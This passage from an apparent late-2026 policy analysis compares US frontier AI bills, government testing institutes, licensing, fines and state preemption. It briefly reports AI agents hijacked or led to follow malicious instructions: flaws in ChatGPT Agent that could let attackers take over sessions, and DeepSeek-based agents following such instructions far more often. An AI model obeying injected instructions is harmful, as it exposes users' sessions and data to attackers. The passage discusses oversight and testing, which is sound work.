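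Two more bills followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, two weeks after publishing an outline. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations. Each would also let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

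| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | Draft SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who sets safety standards | No binding federal standards | The regulator, through its licensing regime | The government |
| Control over releases | The government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |
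| Republican sponsor | None so far | None | Celeste Maloy |

The MONITOR Act puts the burden on the developer, who could not release a model until the regulator approved it. Under the other two, officials would have to decide to stop a model and would need enough evidence to defend that decision. Licensing is therefore the stronger safeguard when a model's dangers are unclear. It is also more open to abuse, since an official could hold back a company's product by delaying a decision.

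The SAFE draft is the most demanding of the three in other respects. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release, which addresses a gap in the European law and in the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could limit how quickly a company's models improved and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

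The draft's main weakness is its timing. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but that most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would not have the embedded evaluators who were supposed to advise when to do so, and would have to rely on state incident reports, voluntary tests and what the company chose to disclose.

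Some delay is unavoidable because the government has to write standards and hire people. But Congress could start with duties that need little preparation, such as reporting incidents and preserving records, and phase in the rest. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text, so the dates may change.

Other bills would give the job to security agencies:

- The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers before release. It would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more.
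- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

Even the lower of those fines exceeds the daily revenue, about $1.4 million, of a company at the bill's $500 million revenue threshold. But the kill-switch bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not have applied to the event that prompted it, the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

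### Whether Congress will pass any of them

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Legislation will still be hard to pass, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), because Congress moves slowly and President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

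Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would be 11 short of the 67 votes they need in the Senate and up to 31 short of the 290 they need in the House. A bill will probably need Trump to accept it, or another incident alarming enough to change many Republicans' minds.

Bipartisan support for federal law also depends on whether it would override state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws. Some Republicans also oppose giving up state laws in exchange for federal rules. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing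 the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### Approval without a licensing law

The Trump administration already influences releases without a statute. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, it told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

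OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview because the government asked it to. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to make the model generally available. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, regards this as formalising government approval of frontier models. Hashim and colleagues similarly describe the MONITOR Act as formalising the administration's current approach.

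In July, OpenAI agreed to a request that the order gave officials no power to enforce, so "formalising" overstates what happened. It is fair to call the practice informal approval, because a company that ignored such a request would risk its relationship with a government that is also its customer and could prosecute it.

Informal approval is quick and seems manageable with five American developers. But a developer that gets an unwelcome answer has no statutory standard to cite and no right of appeal, and one that refuses to cooperate may face no penalty. A licensing law would solve both problems and make it easier for the public to find out whether officials had treated similar models alike.

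### What government testers can do by agreement

The British and American governments both have institutes that test frontier models, but neither institute can compel a developer to submit one. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. It grew out of a taskforce to which the government had committed an initial £100 million. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models. It has often had access to models before release, but Anthropic showed in September 2026 that a developer can decline.

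CAISI has an even weaker legal basis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in 2025 out of the former US AI Safety Institute, so a later secretary could presumably abolish it. The June House draft would have written CAISI into law. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major models before and after release.

Voluntary testing can still be useful. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Developers have good reason to welcome this kind of help, since it protects their customers and doesn't delay a launch for long.

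Government testers can also examine some models without the developer's permission. The same month, CAISI tested models from DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download, and published the results. CAISI found that agents based on one of them were on average twelve times as likely as the American models it tested to follow malicious instructions. Such testing partly solves the problem of foreign developers that refuse to cooperate, but it works only for open models and only after release.

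### Can CAISI test every frontier model?

Money has been one constraint. Congress provided up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute in the 2024 financial year, and the June House draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Even if Congress authorised that amount, it might not later provide it.

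Specialist reviews would need about ten full-time testers per developer, according to the earlier estimate, or 50 for five developers and 110 for eleven. If each tester cost $500,000 a year, including computing power and secure facilities, a CAISI budget of $100 million would pay for 200, enough to cover today's frontier developers with staff left for repeat tests and incidents. A budget of $10 million would pay for 20, enough for only two developers.

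Recruitment would be harder than the budget suggests, because CAISI would have to hire many of its 200 testers from the few organisations that already do this work. Civil service salaries would put it at a disadvantage against companies whose staff stand to become rich.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of a framework based on a compulsory CAISI evaluation. CAISI couldn't block a release under that framework, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The evaluation requirement would therefore bind companies only to the extent that CAISI could meet its deadlines. The American AI Security Act has a similar exception for late reviews, although it would otherwise generally require developers to follow the NSA's recommendations.

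Such exceptions protect companies from government delays, but they also give developers a reason to submit several complicated models at once. A better rule might allow a release after the agency misses a deadline only if an approved private evaluator has found the model safe. Congress could also let the agency review the most capable models first and clear minor updates quickly.

The Institute for Security and Technology also suggests that, with roughly five frontier labs, government testing could be faster to set up than a new market of private assessors, and more independent. This is a good argument for starting with public testers, since the government can afford to supervise a small group directly. The argument weakens as the number of developers grows, and with fifty the government would almost certainly need private help.

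Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-sponsored the NSA bill, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about classified threats. An agency can compare a model's advice on weapons with secret intelligence, whereas a nonprofit may not know which answers are dangerous. But the NSA also uses hacking tools, so Congress should consider what the agency may do with a new vulnerability that a model reveals during a review.

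### What compulsion adds

The table separates the powers that regulators have from those that lawmakers have only proposed.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Largest fine | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
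| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | $1 million per violation per day | In the revised version |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | $20 million a day | Yes |
| Australian plan | Announcement | Not set | Not announced |

Public rules most clearly outperform voluntary ones in covering companies that choose not to join. Meta could refuse to sign the European Code and stay out of the first round of its rivals' standards body, but it can't opt out of the AI Act while it offers a covered model in Europe. A careful developer also loses less business when its competitors have to run similar tests.

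The power to compel disclosure should also help regulators detect problems. A regulator that can demand source code and internal records can look beyond the questions a developer chose, whereas METR was limited to such questions at OpenAI. It can also collect incident reports from every company and notice a pattern that no single evaluator would see. This advantage is smaller where the law requires only self-reporting, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

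The sanctions vary too much to judge as a group. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to matter to the richest developers, but a fine under SB 53 probably isn't. The power to stop a model matters more than either fine, because it removes the early release that made cheating worthwhile. At Peach Bottom, too, the shutdown achieved more than the fines.

### Skill, foreign models and conflicting rules

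A regulator with strong powers can still make bad technical judgements. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful and the reasons for their behaviour become less clear. A right to inspect internal records doesn't solve that problem, because the developer may not understand the model either. None of these regulators has yet shown that it can identify a dangerous model that the developer's tests missed and keep it off the market.

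Another doubt is whether regulation will come soon enough. Hashim and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who advises CAISI, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current path. Many experts expect much slower progress, but if he is even roughly right, a safety system that starts in late 2028 could be too late to govern the models its sponsors worry about most. Voluntary deadlines, such as those under the White House Accord, can fill only part of the gap.

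Governments can regulate foreign developers only if those developers want something from them. Australia plans to cover companies that "wish to operate" there, and the EU can keep a company from selling to nearly all of western Europe. Neither can do much about a Chinese model that a customer downloads and runs on its own computers, but governments can still regulate the customer. A bill that Gottheimer introduced in October with Representative Nick LaLota would ban Chinese open-weight models from American government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The ban would reduce demand for these models, but it would apply to safe and unsafe models alike, so it would give Chinese developers no reason to submit to testing.

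Differing rules raise the cost of compliance even when each rule is reasonable. For example, a developer whose model helped cause a serious cyber breach might have to report it within five days under the European Code, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, and each authority defines a reportable incident differently. The developer can manage the three deadlines by meeting the shortest, but it would be much harder to satisfy three regulators that wanted different tests, each requiring its own confidential access to the model.

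Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, made a broader case for consistent rules at a panel on 1 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he said inconsistent rules could burden smaller businesses most. He cited online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they can collect to do it. His argument is weaker for frontier testing because the main state duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

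Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, objected on the same panel to blocking state AI laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". States have given Congress several models to copy. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections, so that companies would have a common standard and the public would lose no safeguards. States could still go further under the three December bills, and a developer would then have to meet the federal rules plus whatever the strictest state added. That extra burden seems tolerable while only a few states regulate frontier models, but it would be more serious if a dozen each demanded a separate evaluation before release. Congress could limit it by requiring states to accept a federal test result unless they had identified a risk that the test didn't cover.
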